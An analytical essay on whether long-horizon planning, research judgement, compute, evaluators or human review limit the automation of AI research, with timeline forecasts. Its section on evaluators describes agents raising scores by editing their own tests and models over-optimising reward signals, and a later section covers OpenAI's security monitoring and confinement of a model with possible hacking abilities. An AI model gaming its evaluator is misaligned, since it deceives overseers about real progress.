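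Anthropic compared Claude's ideas for the next step in a research task with those of its own researchers. It took coding sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that temporarily sent the session off course. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. In April 2026, it preferred the idea from Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

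Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. Suppose a researcher makes a good choice 80% of the time and a model only 64% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the researcher chose badly, the model would still have the better idea at least 64% of the time.

Anthropic also ran the test at 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. This checked whether the judge always favoured Claude's suggestions. But picking strong moves favours the researchers, just as picking detours favours Claude, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often Claude would win at a typical moment. If every decision were either a detour or a strong move, and Claude won 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves, it would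 win half of all decisions only if about 68% were detours. If one in ten were detours, it would win about 24%.

Anthropic acknowledges that the models and researchers weren't compared on equal terms, and uses the researchers' choices as a fixed baseline for comparing models. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore more informative than either figure alone, though with only 129 moments, either percentage could easily be off by eight or nine points. Some detours may have followed advice from the Claude model that the researcher was using. That model would probably repeat its bad advice in the test, which would make its successor look better by comparison. The judge also knew where the researcher's step had led but had to guess where the model's would have led.

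The sessions already had a goal. Noticing that an investigation isn't making progress and choosing another step are part of revising a plan, so this study is evidence about planning as much as about judgement.

### Can models tell good research from bad?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement about whole projects. Models compared pairs of AI safety research proposals, and their choices were checked against those of experienced safety researchers. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark used only their strong preferences. The paper estimates that, on the 92 pairs, experienced researchers would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time.

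With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence that it can judge proposals at all. The gap between 60% and 77% is much less likely to be due to chance.

The gap may still not mean the models chose worse, because the benchmark measures agreement with researchers rather than whether a project would succeed. A commenter on *TASTE* also estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. A lab deciding how to spend months of work would want more thought from both the people and the model.

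*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compares models' preferences with the future directions that researchers proposed in 19 machine learning papers, without treating the researchers' choices as correct. Some models consistently preferred different directions from the researchers, and different models often shared these preferences. The models' preferences aren't necessarily worse, but a lab that ran thousands of agents on one model might try the same idea thousands of times, while a thousand researchers would probably try a wider range of ideas.

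Spotting flawed experiments is a test with clearer right answers. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiments from published papers and changed a few words in each to introduce a serious flaw. The altered version might, for example, give one method more tuning than its rival, or measure something other than what the experiment claims to test. Models saw each of 1,858 pairs in both orders and got credit only if they picked the sounder design both times, so guessing would score 25%.

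Claude Opus 5 scored 78%, and the older Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Opus 5's score may understate its ability, because the benchmark excludes pairs that were easy for some models, and people who checked a sample estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid. But some of the models' mistakes would be dangerous in a real project. One model chose a design that leaked information about the answers over a sound one, because the leaky design disclosed the leak and the sound one didn't specify its procedure.

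### Who had the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models?

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas in its two latest models came from. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named, though models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

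The answers are recollections, and people may remember their own contributions better than a model's. Asking about main ideas also leaves out the many small improvements that go into a model. Still, the answers fit OpenAI's other evidence that people make most of the choices. According to iXBT, one pretraining researcher claimed to know better than the models which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

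The same researchers value agents highly for other work. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than have both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. They can hold this preference and still believe that people supply the important ideas.

OpenAI found that high-level planning is a minimal share of its agents' output, but this may not mean that planning is the missing skill. The list of research tasks OpenAI used to sort the output has a "Decide" phase, which covers choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Designing an experiment belongs to a different phase. If OpenAI's "high-level planning" means the work in "Decide", much of it is research judgement.

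### Is judgement just planning with slower feedback?

There is a good case that planning and judgement are one skill. Choosing a research problem is a step towards a larger goal, such as a more capable model. A planner that could foresee the result of every research direction would choose the best one. On this view, models are worse at choosing projects than at choosing the next command because they rarely find out whether a project was a good choice.

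Suppose one way of choosing ideas succeeds 20% of the time and another 10%. A lab would need to test about 200 ideas chosen each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Those 400 tests take about 17 days if each lasts an hour, but a century if each lasts three months, unless the lab can run many at once. For a similar reason, reinforcement learning can much more easily teach a model which quick fixes work than which research directions succeed.

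Much of what researchers call taste also fits the definition of long-horizon planning. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and has it design experiments and interpret the results. The same separate coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so a model can't gain an advantage by writing better code. If a model matches the best human expert's score using half as much computing power for experiments, it has twice the expert's "experimental taste". Since the problem is already chosen, this ability is mostly planning.

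Judging ideas may be a separate skill from planning, because some mistakes have nothing to do with the length of a task. A model that prefers a flawed experiment in *Tampered ML* has only two short designs to compare. It only has to notice that one experiment can't support its conclusion, which doesn't require foreseeing months of work. Agents that planned further ahead could still make this mistake, and would then build more work on the false result.

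Planning is also no use if the goal is wrong. Suppose a lab tells an agent to raise a model's score on a set of coding problems, and the agent plans the project perfectly. The model might learn to solve those specific problems while getting worse at the work customers want. Somebody has to decide whether the score still measures anything useful, which is part of the evaluation problem Dehghani considers critical.

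*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that models' main weakness may be choosing an approach, the step between choosing a goal and carrying out the work. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers available in 2025, which the study compared with research published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods to the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human ones on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models don't seem to have been finding good opportunities that people had missed.

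The comparison is biased towards people, because published papers mostly contain ideas that survived testing. But it is still evidence against the view that models mainly need help choosing a direction. Turning a promising direction into a workable approach is closer to planning than to choosing goals.

Better long-horizon planning would therefore give a model much of what Anthropic calls judgement, including knowing when to abandon an approach and what to try instead. It wouldn't by itself make the model better at recognising unsound evidence or deciding whether a goal is worthwhile. Dehghani's explanation is much more plausible if "long-horizon" includes these abilities, but then it involves more than one missing skill.

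### Does most progress need much judgement?

Anthropic considers the objection that the choices people still make matter most. It replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never develops good judgment about which ideas to try, researchers who leave everything else to it can each direct far more work. Anthropic also thinks this judgment may be another ability that models lack at first and later learn, as they did with explaining jokes.

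According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it overnight. The agent found improvements he had missed. Karpathy thinks researchers at the major labs trust their intuition too much and should let agents work without them where success can be measured objectively, but he doesn't expect the same gains where success is harder to measure.

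Judgement matters more when each test takes more compute. Suppose 20% of a researcher's ideas work, but only 5% of an agent's. To find one that works, the researcher needs five tests on average and the agent needs twenty. The agent's fifteen extra tests use less than eight chip-hours if each takes half an hour on one chip, but about 2.5 million chip-hours if each takes a week on 1,000 chips.

Anthropic's reply is therefore convincing for improvements that take little compute to test, which may well be most of them. It is less convincing for deciding whether a method that works on small models should be used in the next frontier training run. These tests also produce false successes. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and keeps every one that passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate, it will keep about five. An agent that can't tell which results to trust could fill a training recipe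 with changes that do nothing.

Anthropic's argument is also about how fast a lab can improve its models, not whether it can do so without people. If researchers still choose every direction, the lab is only partly automated, however fast its models improve.

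## Would agents that plan well still be held back by compute, evaluation and human review?

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI learns to do 90 hours of that work ten times faster. The 90 hours shrink to nine but the other ten remain, so the project takes 19 hours and goes 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten hours, so it could never go more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

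The ten hours of work that AI can't speed up were a tenth of the project and are now more than half of it. If AI did its part a hundred times faster, those ten hours would be 92% of the total. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its own researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

If planning took a quarter of the remaining ten hours and agents did it ten times faster too, the project would go 6.0 times faster instead of 5.3. That is a small gain for solving the problem Dehghani emphasises. It would be much larger if good plans also reduced waiting for experiments, doubt about results or the amount of work people have to check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model, separates AI progress that gives a lab more research per chip from progress that shrinks the share of tasks only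 people can do. In Amdahl's formula, the first kind raises s and the second raises p, and only a higher p lifts the ceiling.

### Can better thinking replace large experiments?

Labs use far more compute to find out how to train a model than to train the final version. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that most R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. Wu's paper on the economics of self-improvement cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

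Thinking harder can't replace all of these experiments, because some improvements show their full value only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with scale. The Transformer needed about 1/8 of the compute of the older design it replaced to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about 1/29 to reach a better level. The researchers extrapolated that its advantage was about 77-fold for the largest models of 2017.

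A lab that tested the Transformer only on small models would still have chosen it, because an eightfold gain is hard to miss. It could, however, miss ideas that have no visible effect in a small model and a large effect in a big one. An agent might think of such an idea, but it would need a large training run to find out that it worked.

Small experiments can still predict a good deal. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million weights to predict the error of models with up to 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest model they had fitted. The predictions were good only after very thorough tuning. They found no reliable pattern when they tried 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate forecast. Tuning this thoroughly is feasible with small models because compute grows with the square of a model's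 size when the training data grows in proportion. One run with a billion weights uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

They then tested the method on the question of where to put a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle this. The small experiments favoured the answer that is now standard, using about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-weight model. But the forecast for much larger models depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same lowest possible error. If the lowest errors could differ, the rejected design was predicted to eventually perform better.

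The method also works only for research that leaves the training data unchanged. With fixed data, two models with the same prediction error have roughly the same abilities, so researchers can use the error as an easy substitute for testing them. But labs constantly change their data, and models trained on different data can have the same error and different abilities. Testing abilities directly is not always possible either. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some benchmarks, models do no better than chance until their developers train them with a lot of compute.

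Within these limits, planning can reduce the compute needed to test ideas. Suppose a lab has 20 ideas, and a full-size test of each takes one unit of compute. Testing them all at full size takes 20 units. Testing each with 1/64 of that compute, then running the best four at full size, takes about 4.3 units. But an idea that helps only at full size would fail the small test, and the lab would never find out that it had missed it. Researchers already screen ideas this way, so agents would have to do it better than people to save any compute.

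### Can more research labour make up for scarce compute?

Economists put this question in terms of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how much a company changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, enough extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is below one, extra researchers eventually stop helping.

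In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got two incompatible results. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but about zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computing has become much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive as models have grown.

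The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. A later paper by Wu and Whitfill calls the findings inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a better test, in which a lab would give its teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their progress.

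Even if compute limits research, the limit may be a long way off. A common formula for research output is (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is compute, L is research labour, γ is the weight on compute, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If compute and labour have equal weight, unlimited labour can at most double output when ρ = −1, which is Amdahl's law, but can multiply it by 32 when ρ = −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 to illustrate the argument and gets a ceiling of about 30. Nobody has measured ρ well, so compute could cap the pace of progress at twice today's or at thirty times.

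Whitfill and Wu think labour might replace compute because more careful researchers could choose better experiments and need fewer of them. This is largely a matter of planning, so if they are right, agents that plan well would relieve the shortage of compute, though by an unknown amount. Such agents could do less to shorten the time each generation of models takes. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models the delay between improving an AI system and getting better research from its successor. As research speeds up, this delay becomes the limit. Agents that plan well can do other work during the wait, but the lab still has to train and check the new model before using it.

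### Why must the evaluator stay out of the agent's reach?

An agent that can edit its own tests can easily raise its score. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore recommends letting agents change their tools, memory and instructions, but scoring them with something they can't alter. Karpathy's automated tuning of a small language model worked this way. The agent kept a change only if it reduced the model's error on a separate set of text. Of about 700 experiments, around 20 produced improvements that carried over, and together they cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The process worked despite so many unsuccessful experiments because the agent couldn't change how the error was measured.

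A measure can also fail when nobody tampers with it. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known result that as a model is trained to score higher on a reward model, the true quality of its answers rises, peaks and then falls. An agent that planned better might simply pass the peak sooner.

A July 2026 survey found that the evaluator was the recurring limit in every kind of self-improvement it covered, from revising an answer to automating research, because each loop replaces a person's judgement with a signal and can't reliably select improvements that the signal doesn't detect. In one experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. By the end, each revision was adding 55% less new material. When the models received a single outside check in the third round, their revisions began adding more new material again.

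Chen and colleagues call the link between strong evaluators and strong improvement a pattern, not a measured law. Tasks with strong evaluators also tend to be better defined, which may explain part of the link. But weak evaluators have misled people about automated research. In the ResearchArena study, automated reviewers that read only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. When reviewers could also examine the code and results, the agents' work looked worse.

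The best counterexample in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes, launched the training, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the top human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, its internal test scores rose to record highs while its score on the external test stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a very high internal score as a reason to reject a candidate.

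That is good planning, and it made a bad evaluator much less harmful. But the system needed the external score to detect the problem, and people had set the objective and the range of changes it could try. Planning can help a lab get more out of its evaluators, for example by repeating doubtful runs or holding back some of the test data, but it can't supply a trustworthy measure where the lab has none.

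### What happens when people can't check the work fast enough?

At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. The company cites this as an example of Amdahl's law but gives no figures for the backlog. If an engineer can review ten changes a day and agents produce forty, the queue grows by thirty a day, and faster agents would make it grow faster. Anthropic has the same problem outside engineering, where employees working with Claude come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

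One response is Anthropic's automated reviewer, which the company estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. That is encouraging, because those bugs had got past every check in use at the time. But the test didn't count the bugs that people had caught and Claude would have missed, so it shows what Claude can add to human review but not whether Claude can replace human reviewers. And if engineers merge eight times as much code with the same rate of serious bugs, catching a third of them still leaves 5.3 times as many as before.

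Better planning would shorten the queue for human review if agents dropped their weaker ideas before submitting them. It could also make each review harder. A person can check a small code change by reading it, but to check a three-week project they have to judge a long chain of decisions, any of which may be based on a false result. An agent that produced one such project instead of fifty small changes might not save its reviewer any time.

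A lab can also stop requiring human review, but that decision would depend on how much it trusted its agents, not on how well they planned. Keeping people involved doesn't have to be slow, either. In Burtsev's model, the key quantity is the fraction of AI's potential contribution that makes it into the next system. That fraction can be high with people in the loop if they check the work efficiently, and it can be low even without them if much of the work fails its tests or can't run safely. Outsiders can't tell how much review slows Anthropic compared with a shortage of compute, because the company redacted METR's details about its bottlenecks.

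### How much do safety restrictions slow research?

Some limits are deliberate. After the July 2026 breach of its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra, released in September as GPT-6 Astra, were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems.

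The new monitoring continuously uses compute equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to generate their output. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if the system flags it as a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips before the restriction, and that the total allocation fell by about 2%.

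That doesn't mean the restriction slowed progress by 2%. Experiments on weaker models may contribute much less to the next frontier model, and OpenAI didn't measure what researchers learned from them. The comparison also starts after the July shutdown, which had already sharply reduced reinforcement learning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the figures come from a single company that wanted its restriction to work.

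Planning helps a lab find other uses for its chips, as OpenAI's researchers did, but it can't lift the restriction on Astra and may lead to new ones. OpenAI restricted Astra because of what the model might be able to do, and an agent that could plan a month of research could probably also plan a long cyberattack.

### Would only compute remain?

Like Dehghani, Anthropic expects compute to be the main limit once AI development is fully automated. The pace would then depend entirely on how much compute was available and how quickly AI systems found ways to use it more efficiently.

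The claim that these limits would disappear is partly true by definition if research is fully automated, because full automation includes judging the results. A lab that still waited for people to review code or decide what counts as an improvement would not have achieved it. The claim is much less plausible if agents only become good at long-horizon planning. A lab with such agents would use its compute better, but it would still have unreliable evaluators, a backlog of work for people to check, and safety rules that tightened as its agents improved.

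Some limits would probably remain even with full automation. If a lab wants to know whether people who rely on a model's advice are better off after three months, it has to wait three months, however many chips it owns. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Dehghani's colleagues at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that frictions of some kind would eventually slow a self-improving process, but they say nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

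Compute is still the best candidate for the largest remaining limit, since every experiment needs it and planning can reduce the amount needed but not eliminate it. Supplying it takes money and engineering, but can also depend on local support. According to Wu's paper, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

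## What do forecasts of full automation assume about long tasks?

Forecasters often predict full automation by choosing a task length that seems long enough and estimating when AI's time horizon will reach it. In late summer 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Four brought up task length as a key measure of progress. One said that if METR's trend holds, "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away.

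At the current pace of progress on METR's tasks, the time horizon of public models will rise from 27 hours to 40 in about two months. But none of the work in Anthropic's August index was fully autonomous, so a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks now looks like too low a threshold for full automation.

### Turning a time horizon into a date

If the horizon is H hours today and doubles every d months, it reaches L hours after d × log₂(L/H) months. The table shows this time for a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

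| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 2.2 hours at 50% success, OpenAI's real work | 5 months | 31 months | 49 months |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, OpenAI's real work | 3.6 months | 33 months | 46 months |

The first row puts a month-long horizon in September 2027, and the third puts it in the summer of 2029. Both rows use the same doubling time, so the two-year difference comes from their starting points. The first date depends on the assumption that succeeding half the time on well-specified, checkable tasks is good enough. A lab that left agents to work alone for a month would probably want reliability closer to that in the third row.

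The third row instead assumes that reliability on real work will grow as fast as METR's horizon. So far it hasn't, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If OpenAI's 80% horizon went from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October and kept that pace, it would take about 18 years to reach a working month. But with slightly different success rates, the October figure would be 34 minutes and the same calculation would give less than three and a half years, so these data can't support a date for reaching a working month.

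Forecasters also have to judge which task length to use as the target. A working year is 3.6 doublings longer than a working month, which adds 13 months to the forecast at METR's pace. The trend doesn't show which of these lengths, if either, AI would have to reach before a lab could do without people.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, built a much more detailed model on the same idea. It first predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the time horizon such an AI would need and how horizons grow with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. These choices determine how much effective compute an Automated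 Coder requires. The model then estimates when a lab will have that much, allowing for AI to speed up the research along the way.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) assumes that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, and his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The shorter target removes 1.6 doublings, which accounts for only six or seven months of that change.

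Whether doublings speed up or slow down matters even more. They could speed up, since an agent that can manage a year-long project might need few new skills for a two-year one. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then grow from 27 hours to a working year in 17 months, compared with 22 at a constant doubling time, and would become infinite after 36. If each doubling took 10% longer instead, reaching a working year would take 29 months. From a starting horizon of 16 minutes, it would take 27 months with the speedup and 87 with the slowdown.

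METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this setting alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By August, the AI Futures Project considered the strong disagreement about the setting a serious weakness. The group was also unsure which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did.

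It therefore gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. In the simple version, the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the Automated Coder's arrival at about May 2028. If the current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

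Forecasters can define a target for uplift, or how much AI speeds people up, more easily than one for task length, but uplift is harder to measure. Kokotajlo's estimates drew partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

### Forecasts without task length

METR's simpler model leaves out time horizons. Its author, Thomas Kwa, helped introduce the time horizon in 2025 but thinks it is too poorly defined to settle how quickly the trend's slope is changing. He instead uses the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. In the model, this share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, rising fastest around 50% and slowing as it approaches 100%.

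Kwa guesses that the share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that raising it from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. At the middle of these ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in January. At that rate, the share would reach 99% in 5.7 years, or late 2031. In Kwa's simulations, AI also speeds up research, further improvements become harder to find, and computing power grows more slowly after 2029. The median date for 99% automation in these simulations is 2032.

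The model never reaches full automation, because Kwa deliberately assumed that the automated share of work only approaches 100%. At 99%, people would still do 1% of the work, so by Amdahl's law their labour could become at most 100 times as productive. The model doesn't treat long tasks differently from other tasks. If agents stalled at 90% because they couldn't handle the longest projects, the model's curve and date would both be wrong. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates.

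The AI Futures Project's newest forecast also relies much less on task length. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. It defines this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is still short of full automation, because a company could prefer AI alone to people alone and get its best results from both together.

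Three of their methods extend recent trends:

- Research taste, at the recent pace of progress, gives July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Self-reported gains in productivity give mid-2028.

METR's report on Anthropic influenced them most. From it, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which fits the factor of about 1.67 implied by METR's own estimates. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speedup, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

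That date deserves less trust than the others. If a model gave the present a very low probability, its structure may be wrong, and keeping only its most extreme runs doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason and reached no strong conclusion. The agreement between their methods is also less reassuring because much of the evidence, including METR's estimate and the automation levels, describes one company, Anthropic.

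The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Eleven months later, a report on one lab helped move Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### How far apart are the forecasts?

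Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives a date for when AI will match the best human AI researchers. Patel, a podcaster, also hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel's summary of it, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gives Erdil's median forecast for "full automation" but doesn't define the term. Erdil may mean the automation of all work, which would be much harder than matching the best AI researchers.

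| Forecaster | What is forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Less than 50% likely in 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| METR | 99% automation of AI research and development | 2032 |
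| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views are closer than they appear in the table. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both think such an explosion is likely enough to need a serious plan.

Earlier this year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his view. According to Noahpinion, Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, in which great persistence turns up many results that people had missed. Under this argument, an agent doesn't need to plan a year-long project, but it does need a good way to check results, which much of AI research lacks.

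OpenAI's date is a goal and may not be the date the company considers most likely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters underestimated progress over 18 months, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that the progress those leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. Stretching OpenAI's remaining 15 months by the same ratio gives a range from March 2028 to September 2030, though Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

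Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, who disagreed less about dates than about whether the path to full automation was clear. Those at frontier labs mostly expected steady improvements to be enough, while academics more often thought a conceptual breakthrough would be needed. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and 11 mentioned limits on computing power.

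Fifteen of the researchers interviewed distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Only four brought up task length as a key metric, so even in 2025, many of these researchers didn't think AI mainly lacked the ability to work for longer. The sample is not representative, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews predate most of the past year's progress.

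### Would progress then speed up or fade?

Full automation would not guarantee that progress kept accelerating. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, but each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last if r is above 1 and takes longer if r is below 1.

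In the simplest model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If the first doubling took six months, this range would include very different futures:

- With r = 0.45, the second doubling would take 14 months and the third 33. Progress would fade.
- With r = 1.07, the second would take 5.7 months and the tenth four. Progress would speed up, but slowly.
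- With r = 2.52, the second would take four months and the third 2.6. The model would reach infinite efficiency within 18 months, so something outside it would have to stop the process.

The paper gives a separate estimate of 3.45 for progress that lets AI take over more kinds of research task. The threshold is again 1, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The central estimates point to acceleration, but the intervals also include values at which it would fade.

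More AI researchers don't mean proportionally more research. They may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges. Standard growth models assume that every doubling in the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for very large numbers of researchers, though its author still thinks a technological explosion is likely. Even if AI agents can plan long tasks, a lab can't finish a year-long project in a day by giving it to 365 of them if each step depends on the last.

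Burtsev offers a way to apply the threshold while people are still involved, using a "recursive reproduction number" equal to χa/σ. Here, a is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they shrink.

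A lab can improve quickly without crossing this threshold of 1, for example by buying more chips, and a lab just above it may look ordinary at first. Even well above 1, the pace has a limit. With a number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, an initial advantage can grow by at most half every six months, however much research the lab does.

Crossing the threshold need not be permanent. In one of Burtsev's examples, σ equals 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to the limit of the current approach to AI. If χa stays at 3, the number starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit, and is 0.75 halfway there. A new approach could move the limit and start the process again. Labs can also push one another over the threshold. If two labs each have a number of 0.7 alone, but improvements at each also feed into the other with a strength of 0.4, their combined number is 1.1.

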